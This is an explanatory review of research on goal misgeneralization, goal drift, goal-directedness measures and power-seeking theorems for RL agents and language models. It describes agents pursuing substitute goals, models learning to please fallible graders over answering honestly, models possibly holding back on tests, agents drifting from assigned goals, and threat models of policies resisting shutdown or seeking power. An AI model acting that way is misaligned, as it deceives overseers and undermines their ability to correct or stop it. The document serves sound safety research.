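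Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization formally using Orseau and colleagues' test for distinguishing agents from devices. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the new environment but its behaviour there still fits an agent with some goal better than a mechanical rule. They tried the definition on scripted trajectories in a 20-by-20 grid. The test gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent produced the trajectories that went straight to the goal's old position, and the same for those that went to its new one. For trajectories that wandered at random until they met a memorized path, the probability was 7%. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

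### Separating goals that coincide in training

Moving the coin shows only that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin. It might have learned to go right or to go to the wall, and these also coincide in training. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. It did so all 114 times that it reached the wall, and kept going right. (By the earlier rule, 114 runs without an exception still allow exceptions in about 2.6% of cases.)

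The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. The critic's predictions were highest when the agent was at the wall, and in a comparison of 950 images, the presence of the coin made no clear difference to them. But the actor moved the agent through the wall, so someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

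Each of these tests changes one feature and leaves the rest as they were in training. If the researchers had moved the coin, removed the wall and redrawn the background at once, a failure could have had any of several causes, including an inability to process unfamiliar images. For the same reason, they checked separately that the agents could still get through the levels.

The features can also be properties of an object, such as its shape and colour. In one maze, the reward in training was a yellow diagonal line at a random position. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to choose between the right shape and the right colour. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. This isn't clearly a mistake, because nothing in training had established whether "yellow" or "line" was the goal.

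Another maze experiment varied the ratio of keys to chests. The agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

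The number of tests grows quickly. If five features always occur together in training, there are ten pairs to separate, and more combinations if the policy responds to several features at once. Researchers can also test only for features they have thought of. Having the program list the candidates can reduce this problem. Armstrong and colleagues' method produced two possible rewards that both fitted the training data, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end, and showed a person an example of each. After the person picked the coin, further training raised the agent's success rate to 71.70%. The method is proprietary, and the result comes from the company that owns it and covers a single game.

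### Goal scores under changed conditions

Coinciding goals also affect MEG. Suppose the cheese is always to the mouse's right in training, and the mouse learns to always go right. The table shows the mouse's MEG scores, in nats, as we move the cheese without changing the mouse.

| Share of trials with cheese on the right | Score for "get the cheese" | Score for "go right" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
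| 80% | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the first row, the two goals predict the mouse's behaviour equally well. As the cheese moves, the score for cheese falls to 0 while the score for going right stays the same. The score for cheese returns to its maximum in the last row because MEG in its usual form gives perfect avoidance the same score as perfect pursuit. An evaluator who tested only the first and last conditions, and left out the sign, would see a perfect score for cheese both times.

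MacDermott and colleagues suggest, as future work, using such shifts to tell true goals from spurious ones. A true goal would predict behaviour well across many changes of environment, whereas a spurious one would do so only while it coincided with the true one. For the mouse, the test amounts to reporting each goal's lowest score in the table, which is 0 for the cheese and 0.69 for going right.

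### Rare situations and fallible judges

The coin is still the standard example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain goal misgeneralization as one way AI models become misaligned. The report distinguishes this from goal misspecification, where the goal a developer or user gives the model is an imperfect substitute for the intended one. More recent research has mainly explained when goal misgeneralization can happen and how training might prevent it.

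Abdel Sadek and colleagues study training in which a small share of situations distinguish the intended goal from a substitute. Suppose a mouse is trained to reach cheese in mazes, the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of them, and the maximum reward per maze is 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average reward can produce this mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of mazes after training, and the mouse loses more than 0.8 in each of those, its average loss exceeds 0.72.

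They also prove that a different training objective prevents this. An adversary chooses the mazes where the policy's regret is highest, rather than drawing them from a fixed mix. The corner-seeking mouse does badly when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary would keep choosing such mazes until the mouse learned to follow the cheese. If training brings the worst-case regret to within 0.01 of the minimum, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average under any mix of mazes from the same collection.

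The guarantee makes strong assumptions. The adversary must be able to produce situations that reveal goal misgeneralization, and the reward must be correct in those situations. The guarantee also assumes a perfect adversary, and the bound gets worse in proportion to how far the real adversary is from perfect. In experiments on computer-generated grid worlds, standard training produced goal misgeneralization. Training with an adversary was more robust to it, but didn't always find a policy with the lowest worst-case regret. Some versions of adversarial training still led to misgeneralization, though the more advanced versions did so less often.

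The assumption of a correct reward is hard to meet when the reward comes from someone's judgement. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may result in goal misgeneralization, and applies this to training a system to answer questions honestly. If a fallible evaluator grades the answers, the system may learn to give whatever answers the evaluator would approve, even if every grade during training was correct, because honesty and predicting the evaluator earn the same reward until the evaluator makes a mistake. The proof does not show how often this happens. To separate the two goals, as moving the coin did, a measurer needs questions that the evaluator gets wrong and the measurer can answer correctly.

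## Testing language model agents for goal pursuit apart from ability

The CoinRun agents kept dodging obstacles while ignoring the coin, so lack of skill did not explain why they missed it. Failures by language model agents are often harder to explain. An agent that builds the wrong tower or buys the wrong stock may be unable to do better, may not be trying very hard, or may be trying to do something else.

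A weak Go player usually loses but may be trying to win just as much as a strong one. Adam Shimi uses this example in *Focus* (2020) to argue against treating competence as goal-directedness. The Go program AlphaGo would lose consistently to the stronger AlphaZero, but it would be odd to conclude that it had stopped pursuing victory. Shimi accepts that goal-directedness may require some minimum competence, because if someone plays badly enough, it is debatable whether they are trying to win at all.

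Shimi's alternative measure, focus, compares a policy with every policy that reinforcement learning could produce if reaching the goal earned a reward, including partly trained ones. A policy close to any of these is highly focused, whether it plays like a beginner or an expert. It is hard to decide how much training to require. If none is required, every policy qualifies, because training could have started from it. Shimi suggested enough training to update the value of every state at least once, but a commenter pointed out that an agent that had visited every state in Go would already be extremely strong. Shimi dropped the condition and had no replacement.

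Another commenter separated two ways an agent can be limited. It may search well but stop early, or search badly but keep going long enough to find the right answer. To tell these apart, we have to measure ability on its own.

### Comparing results with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They test a model's abilities on small subtasks, predict how well it would do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully, and compare the prediction with what it actually does. The score is

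GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀])

R is the agent's total reward, R₀ is the reward from acting at random, and R* is the reward from the best policy available to an agent with the same abilities. A score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and 1 means it makes full use of its abilities. A score above 1 means the measurer has underestimated those abilities.

The tasks involve three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high.

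| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, but build the towers move by move | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
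| Combined | Do the same without being told the heights | All five |

Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and the model can measure any number of times. In one height estimation test, Gemini 1.5 Flash measured a block three times, got 8.90, 10.47 and 8.41 cm, and submitted the average, 9.26 cm. The true height was 9.46 cm, so the estimate was 0.20 cm too low.

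Everitt and colleagues use a simulation to predict performance on Information Gathering. They take the true block heights from the main task, add errors drawn from the model's own height estimates, and pick the two blocks that then look tallest. They repeat this 10,000 times and average the true heights of the resulting towers.

Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 9 cm high. The three possible two-block towers are 14, 15 and 17 cm, so choosing at random gives an average of 15.33 cm. If the simulation picks the best pair 95% of the time and the 15 cm pair otherwise, the predicted average is 16.9 cm. If the model actually picks the best pair only 75% of the time and the 15 cm pair otherwise, its average is 16.5 cm, and its score is (16.5 − 15.33)/(16.9 − 15.33), or about 0.74.

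A second model might be worse at estimating heights, so even the simulation finds the best pair only 75% of the time. If this model also builds towers averaging 16.5 cm, it scores 1. The two models achieve the same result, but only the first could have done better with the abilities it showed.

### Eight models and their blocks

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet; OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo; and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They ran each model 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Both appeared to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the gap was too small to be sure. Several models were fully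 goal-directed on Cognitive Effort.

The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when estimating one height was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took no more and built a suboptimal arrangement. The same model did better in an Information Gathering run with four blocks, where it measured the two tallest four times each and the others once, and found the best tower.

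No model did the Plan and Execute task perfectly, but the scores measure how fully a model uses its ability, so Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly because they built about as well in the full task as in the subtask. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o got lower scores because they built almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the other models on the full task.

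Longer tasks also produce longer texts, which can make language models less accurate. To test this, Everitt and colleagues gave the Gemini models the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. With the partial exception of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the models generally did better this way than on the full task, so text length does not fully explain their worse performance on the full task.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks. Except for some Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of whether a model rebuilds a 15-block tower after it falls. This is some evidence that the score reflects a general tendency of the model, although all the tests involve blocks.

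Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on Information Gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But even with encouragement, it performed far worse than predicted. This is puzzling because the model came close to full goal-directedness on that task in the main experiment.

The method depends on the subtasks revealing what a model can do. If a model also holds back on a subtask, the prediction is too low and the score too high. A model can also fail to see how the subtasks fit together, which would be a failure of planning. Everitt and colleagues checked the transcripts and found that models nearly always had the right approach, though on three tasks the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The researchers also excluded the occasional run that a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of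 steps, but these could be the runs where a model had given up.

A low score reflects only how the model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that skips the second measurement may be very efficiently pursuing another goal its developers trained into it, such as keeping its answers short.

The eight models are old by current standards. Everitt and colleagues tried reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before acting. These models often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. The experiments below include several newer models but do not use this formula.

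### A language model on a grid

In a study published at ICML 2026, Arghal and colleagues address the confound differently. They change the task in ways that should leave its difficulty the same, and they look inside the model, GPT-OSS-20B, for signs of what it has misunderstood.

The main test used grids of five sizes (7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 squares wide) and six densities of obstacles, from open grids to mazes without loops. Each combination had 10 random grids, and the model ran 10 times on each, for a total of 300 grids and 3,000 runs. A run ended when the model reached the goal or had made 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route required. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. All of its moves were optimal on open grids, but only 66.6% were optimal in mazes.

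Some of the mistakes may result from the limit the researchers put on the model's reasoning. They ran it at its "low" reasoning setting because at higher settings it didn't finish reasoning about the larger and denser grids within 10,000 tokens. The results therefore can't show how many of the mistakes would remain without that limit.

Arghal and colleagues then changed the 300 grids in four ways. They reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped the start and the goal, or exchanged its rows and columns. The size, obstacle density and shortest route length stayed the same, so a model that responds only to the task should do equally well on the original and changed grids. They found no significant differences in the success rate or the accuracy of individual moves, with p-values from 0.18 to 0.95.

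A non-significant difference does not show that two rates are equal. If rotating the grids lowered the true success rate from 80% to 77%, the usual test comparing 300 single runs on the original grids with 300 on rotated grids would miss the drop about 85% of the time. Arghal and colleagues' test is more sensitive because it pairs each grid with its changed version and uses ten runs on each. The estimated effects were also small, at most about 0.11. But to show that the rates are practically equal, they would have to choose a difference too small to matter, say two percentage points, and show that the plausible range of differences lies within two points of zero. Their test could also miss a change that makes some grids harder and others easier.

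Irrelevant objects did affect the model. In 17% of runs, it picked up the useless key described earlier. In another test, where the grid had two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Its success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, but a difference of four runs in about 100 pairs could easily be due to chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always suppress this association.

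The researchers had also planned to test grids where fog hides squares the agent has not yet seen. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps and moved toward known dead ends. In a brief trial, the newer GPT-5.1-Thinking also retraced its steps and moved toward dead ends. The researchers dropped this part of the study because they couldn't tell whether these failures came from a lack of ability or a failure to pursue the goal.

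### Reading the model's map

An agent that heads for the wrong square may still be trying to reach the goal if it is mistaken about where the goal is. Arghal and colleagues looked for the agent's belief about the goal's location in the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the activations and a square's coordinates whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

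Before the model started reasoning, the better probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on grids 11 squares wide. A simpler, linear probe managed only 39.1% on those grids, so the information is present but not in a form that a linear probe can read well. The better probe found the goal in 83–99% of cases, depending on grid size, but often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. When it was limited to one square, it was off by less than two steps on average. It was much less reliable at identifying walls.

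After the model reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while information about the next move became easier to read. Another probe was designed to predict the model's next ten moves together.

| Prediction | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move correct | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| Next five moves all correct | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |

This pattern suggests that the model starts with a rough plan for the route and then works mainly on the immediate step. But random guessing is a weak comparison. Routes often continue in the same direction, so a probe that decoded only the goal's rough location would also do better than chance.

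The most relevant test for goal pursuit compares the model's moves with the best moves on the map that the probe decoded.

| Obstacle density | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistaken moves that are optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the mistaken moves would have been optimal if the decoded map had been right. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That would add to the behavioural results, which can't distinguish a wrong map from a lack of effort.

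But the evidence has weaknesses. The explanation works worst in mazes, where the model makes the most mistakes. The real grid also predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map does (86.9% versus 82.5% on average), so the probe must be missing something that the model uses. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal makes the decoded maps fit better than the real grid, but it also makes more moves count as optimal. One set of figures also seems inconsistent, because on the smallest grids 91.5% of moves are reported as optimal on both maps, but only 90.1% as optimal on the decoded map.

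A probe can also detect information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, the researchers took activations from a run in which the agent or goal was in a different place and copied them into the current run. Copying activations at one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying them at all layers at once did, but only at certain positions in the text, such as the description of the grid. Replacing everything the network has computed about the grid is much like giving it a different grid, so this result doesn't show where the model stores its map or how it uses it.

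### Drifting from an assigned goal

An agent may start out pursuing its goal and stop later. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift and measure it by comparing the same agent's behaviour with and without pressure to change goals. In their simulation, a language model manages a stock portfolio with instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. A baseline run without pressure shows how well the agent can follow the instructions. In other runs, the agent receives news reports and emails that favour the other goal, but never direct orders to change.

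If the agent puts 80% of its available budget into suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction, such as keeping stocks the agent should have sold. Both scores count any change in the right direction as 0. This biases the average slightly upward, because random variation can raise a score but can't make it negative. If an agent's results varied around its baseline with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would average about 0.04 without drifting at all.

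The researchers ran each test 20 times on four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the models were simply told to maximize profits and then put under pressure for 30 quarters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, while the two less capable models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Lack of ability doesn't explain why the more capable models drifted more. With emissions as the goal, all four scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A stronger prompt, which told the agent that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal", greatly reduced drift in every case.

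The effect of the prompt makes it unclear whether the agents were drifting at all. The simple instruction didn't tell the agents to ignore the fund's stakeholders, and a human manager might also change course after enough emails from stakeholders. A high score may mean that the agent was trying to do what it thought its employer wanted.

A harder test required agents to pursue profits at first, as a means of reducing emissions later, and then to recognize when to switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and it showed only slight drift through inaction after 64 quarters, or over 90,000 tokens of text. All the models were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

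Arike and colleagues tested several explanations for the drift. Replacing the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length produced much less drift, so length alone was not the main cause. They also filled the first phase with examples of the agent replying in nonsense. Drift increased with the number of examples, which suggests that agents copy the patterns in their earlier replies, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The score also has a weakness, since an agent that copies the nonsense can't use its trading tools and gets the maximum score even though it isn't pursuing another goal.

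The paper did not recommend the test for comparing future models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well on it. The agents had to choose between only two goals, under unusually persistent pressure.

### Taking over from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, confirmed that newer models resist this kind of pressure but found that they can pick up drift from others. The study tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. None showed more than minor fluctuations over 30 quarters of pressure. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, did drift.

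The researchers then took the record of one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. When the inherited record included a change of goal after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully every time.

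In many of these failures, the models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues call this drift because the instructions explicitly covered existing holdings and the same models had recovered fully in other settings. The block experiments use the same reasoning, that a model that does something in one setting can probably do it in another. But the ability may depend on the setting, and fixing a portfolio that someone else has mismanaged is harder than starting with an empty one.

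Unclear instructions explained at least one case, in which GPT-5-mini often failed to follow its goal perfectly until the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. Obedience to the developer's instructions did not predict which models would resist drift. When a user message directly contradicted those instructions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the instructions in all ten runs, although ten runs can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 26%. Qwen3-235B followed them next most often, despite its drift in the other tests, while the Gemini models usually followed the user.

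Menon and colleagues also built a hospital simulation in which the agent must put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and deaths push it to treat the sickest first. The score is the share of insured-uninsured pairs in the wrong order. With two insured and two uninsured patients, for example, putting one uninsured patient ahead of both insured patients gives 2 wrong pairs out of 4, a score of 0.5. After taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, every model except Qwen3-235B recovered well.

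Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, which may explain the difference. The two settings also involve different values, and a model that puts a dying uninsured patient first may be following its training reliably. The score can't be used to distinguish this from losing track of the task. All the inherited records came from one weak model, so it is unclear how often drift would spread between agents in practice.

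### Consistent and random errors

Running the same task many times gives a further clue. An agent pursuing the wrong goal might fail in the same way each time, whereas a confused agent might fail differently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these patterns with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have an average squared error of 9. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

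Multiple-choice answers can't be averaged like this, so the researchers used a version based on KL divergence for them. For programming tasks, they recorded which tests the model's code passed. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models from the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software problems and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

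Errors were less consistent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate overall, and their errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of very capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

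The paper drew several criticisms on LessWrong. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's technical definition of "incoherence" is uninteresting and that the paper shifts between that definition and the word's ordinary meaning. RobertM adds that the results would not justify the conclusions about future alignment even if they had pointed the other way.

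To illustrate the first objection, suppose a model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1, so its incoherence is 10%. A better model has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.75, so its incoherence is 75%, although its answers vary less and its total error is only a tenth as large. It looks more incoherent because its bias has fallen much more than its variance.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, responded by revising the accompanying blog post to state explicitly that the measure is the share of error due to variance, which is separate from the total error and from how consistent successful attempts are. This corrects the wording but makes the conclusion about accidents harder to support. To predict how often an agent will steadily pursue a wrong goal, we need to know the amount of consistent error, which we can't infer from a rising share of random error.

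The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion, because the main experiment groups questions by how long models reason about them. Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, even though accuracy was similar. This comparison removes differences between questions, but a model may reason for longer because it is already confused, so the extra length may not be what causes the incoherence.

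A third post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

Neither bias nor variance reliably indicates whether a model is pursuing a goal. A model that has learned a false fact will give the same wrong answer every time, which counts as bias even if it is trying to answer correctly. Shimi's weak Go player may lose by 5 points in one game and 40 in the next because it makes different mistakes, so much of its error could be variance even though it was trying to win both games.

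## Judging whether robust steering signals dangerous capability

A policy that reaches the same outcome from almost anywhere, and gets back on course when something pushes it off, sounds like a policy that would be hard to stop. We can spell out the worry as an argument:

1. The policy reaches one outcome from many starting states, despite interference.
2. A policy like that will also overcome people's attempts to stop it.
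3. People don't want the outcome.
4. The policy acts in the wider world, not in a closed setting such as a board game.
5. Therefore, the policy is dangerous.

Robustness tests can support the first line, at least for the starting states and perturbations they include, but the conclusion needs all four lines. For example, one checkers program provably never loses from the standard opening position. Yudkowsky regards it as the most powerful optimizer possible for that game, yet it is harmless because it affects only the board and anyone can switch it off.

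### Interference and opposition

An attempt to stop a policy is a kind of perturbation, but one that an opponent chooses. A good recovery rate under random perturbations therefore does not show that the attempt would fail.

Suppose someone adds one wall between two neighbouring squares of the nine-square board, in any of 12 possible places. If the wall and the starting square are both random, policy A (right if possible, otherwise up) still reaches the top right 89% of the time. An opponent who knows this rule would put the wall just below the goal. Policy A then gets stuck whenever it starts in one of the six squares in the lower two rows, and its success rate drops to 33%.

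A policy that finds its way around walls would succeed from every square, wherever the opponent put that one wall. But with two walls, the opponent can seal off the goal's corner, and no policy can get in from outside. A policy could do better only by influencing the opponent before the walls go up, which isn't possible on this board.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point with larger examples. An asteroid heading for Earth is very likely to hit it, but won't steer back if we nudge it off its path. A tiger will follow someone who runs and wait below someone who climbs a tree, but it can't cope with a tank or poisoned meat. The chess computer Deep Blue could respond to any legal move by Garry Kasparov, but Kasparov could have stopped it by knocking it off the table.

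Robustness within a domain is weak evidence that a policy can resist people who are free to act outside that domain. A better test is to put the policy in the same environment as an opposing policy with an incompatible goal, give the opponent as many options as people would have, and record which policy achieves its goal.

### Why many goals might lead to resistance

There is a separate argument for expecting capable policies to resist being stopped, which doesn't start from robustness. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that many ways of choosing a policy favour keeping options open under most of the goals we could give them.

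Their simplest example comes from Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose he picks the outcome with the highest utility, and the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in two of the six possible orders, and survival is best in the other four.

The general theorem uses the same kind of counting. A decision rule takes a parameter as input, such as a utility function. Suppose that whenever a parameter makes the rule favour outcomes in set A, we can rearrange that parameter in n ways that make the rule favour set B, and the results are all different, even across different starting parameters. Then at least n times as many arrangements favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2, because we can swap death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's.

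The rule doesn't have to maximize anything, since one that picks among the three outcomes at random also avoids death more often than not. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that always picks death, because changing its input doesn't change its choice.

Turner and Tadepalli say that a policy seeks power when it moves to states from which an agent could do well on average across a wide range of rewards. The agent can usually reach many other states from these. Staying alive and leaving a room both count as seeking power in this sense.

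The training process has to be retargetable here, not the finished policy. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items. The reinforcement learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing which items earn a reward cannot redirect its policies to other rooms. A better algorithm might explore the next three rooms and find a sword. Its trained policy would stay in the first room if the key there were worth more than the sword, and leave if we swapped the two rewards.

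They speculate that more impressive algorithms tend to be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will therefore tend to produce policies that seek power over people. There are several gaps between the theorem and this prediction.

- The theorem counts parameter settings, but developers don't choose settings at random. If a developer picked one of the two utility functions that favour death 90% of the time, Pac-Man would die 90% of the time and the theorem would still be true.
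- The direction of the tendency depends on what the process can be retargeted between. Suppose the agent in Montezuma's Revenge dies unless its first move is down. If the process is retargetable only over the five possible first actions, most settings lead to one of the four fatal ones. If it is retargetable over final outcomes, most settings favour moving down.
- Changing the reward has to change what the trained policy pursues. As Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge, training doesn't guarantee this.

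Turner and Tadepalli add that their result is no cause for concern if the AI shares human interests or its decision-making isn't retargetable. The result is also concerning only if the options the AI preserves matter. A checkers program is retargetable, because we could retrain it to lose or to keep as many pieces as possible, but the options it preserved would still be moves in checkers. For a system that acts on real computers, the options could include staying switched on. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli thought that training agents was safe because agents couldn't yet learn the complicated sequences of actions this would take, but that becomes less reassuring as agents improve.

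### What success implies about knowledge

A policy that overcomes deliberate opposition in the wider world probably has to reflect a lot about how that world works. Two mathematical results quantify how much we can infer about this from its success alone.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that accept a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach the store room, then press the button", or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, for every goal of this kind. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, we can then recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

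√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

To recover the probabilities, we ask the agent to choose between two goals that exclude each other. For example, one goal might require a slippery step to succeed at most 6 times in 10, and the other more than 6 times in 10. The agent's first move shows which goal it has chosen. We repeat this with different thresholds to find where its choice flips, which gives an estimate of P.

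Suppose an agent achieves half the best possible success rate (δ = 0.5) on all goals of up to 101 steps. For an event with a true probability of 50%, the error is at most 10 percentage points. An agent with a low success rate can therefore still contain an accurate model if it maintains that rate on long enough goals. But for an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the error can be up to 0.0063, about six times the probability itself. The agent may therefore have learned nothing about rare events, which could include disasters.

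The theorem requires competence at many goals, not just from many starting states, so it doesn't apply to policy A on the nine-square board, which has only one goal. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing useful about the probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach in a single step. The theorem covers finite environments that the agent can see completely, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents with an incomplete view and to less general agents.

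The term "world model" can suggest more than the proof shows. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for several kinds of system, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it for any approximation of the transition probabilities. We can extract such an approximation from an agent's choices even if the agent never uses anything like it to plan, just as we could work out the rules of checkers from a large enough table of good moves.

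The other result needs only one goal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an environment with n states and m actions, and treats every set of transition probabilities as equally likely. Learning which policy is optimal then gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

The proof depends on a symmetry between actions. A policy chooses one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ deterministic policies. If we swap the effects of two actions in a state, a policy that chooses the first action does exactly as well as the otherwise identical policy that chose the second did before the swap. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments. Ties are so rare that almost every environment has a single optimal policy. Learning which policy is optimal narrows the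 possible environments to 1/mⁿ of the original set, which provides n log₂ m bits of information.

With nine squares and four moves, there are 262,144 policies, so the optimal one carries 18 bits. A full description of such an environment contains 288 independent probabilities, so the policy provides an average of only one sixteenth of a bit about each. The actual nine-square board is also one of the rare cases where several policies tie for optimal, because going right and then up is as good as going up and then right.

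The figure is the same for any reward that isn't constant across states, so a policy that collects stamps optimally carries as much information about its environment as one that optimally pursues a harmful goal there. Harwood and colleagues also assume that the policy is deterministic, has no memory, sees the whole state and is exactly optimal, which rules out most trained policies. They hope to extend the result to nearly optimal policies.

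Both results concern the policy's knowledge of the environment in which it succeeds. A perfect checkers program contains a lot of information about checkers, but none of it would help the program copy itself to another computer.

### Breadth matters more than the total

This is why breadth matters in Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can build what the other builds, whereas a person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

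Adding up bits across domains hides this difference. A specialist that scores 60 bits in one domain and none in nine others has the same total as a generalist that scores 6 bits in all ten. But suppose a plan has five steps that each require a different skill, and all of them must succeed. A generalist that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the plan 59% of the time. A specialist that succeeds 99.9% of the time at one step and 10% of the time at each of the others completes it about once in 10,000 attempts. Scores listed by domain are therefore more informative than a total.

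Efficiency is part of Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence, but it matters less for danger. He ranks evolution's intelligence at the very bottom because it needed millions of real trials to produce the bee and the beaver. Yet evolution has also produced drug-resistant bacteria. An inefficient process can do plenty of harm with enough time and resources, though people may have longer to respond.

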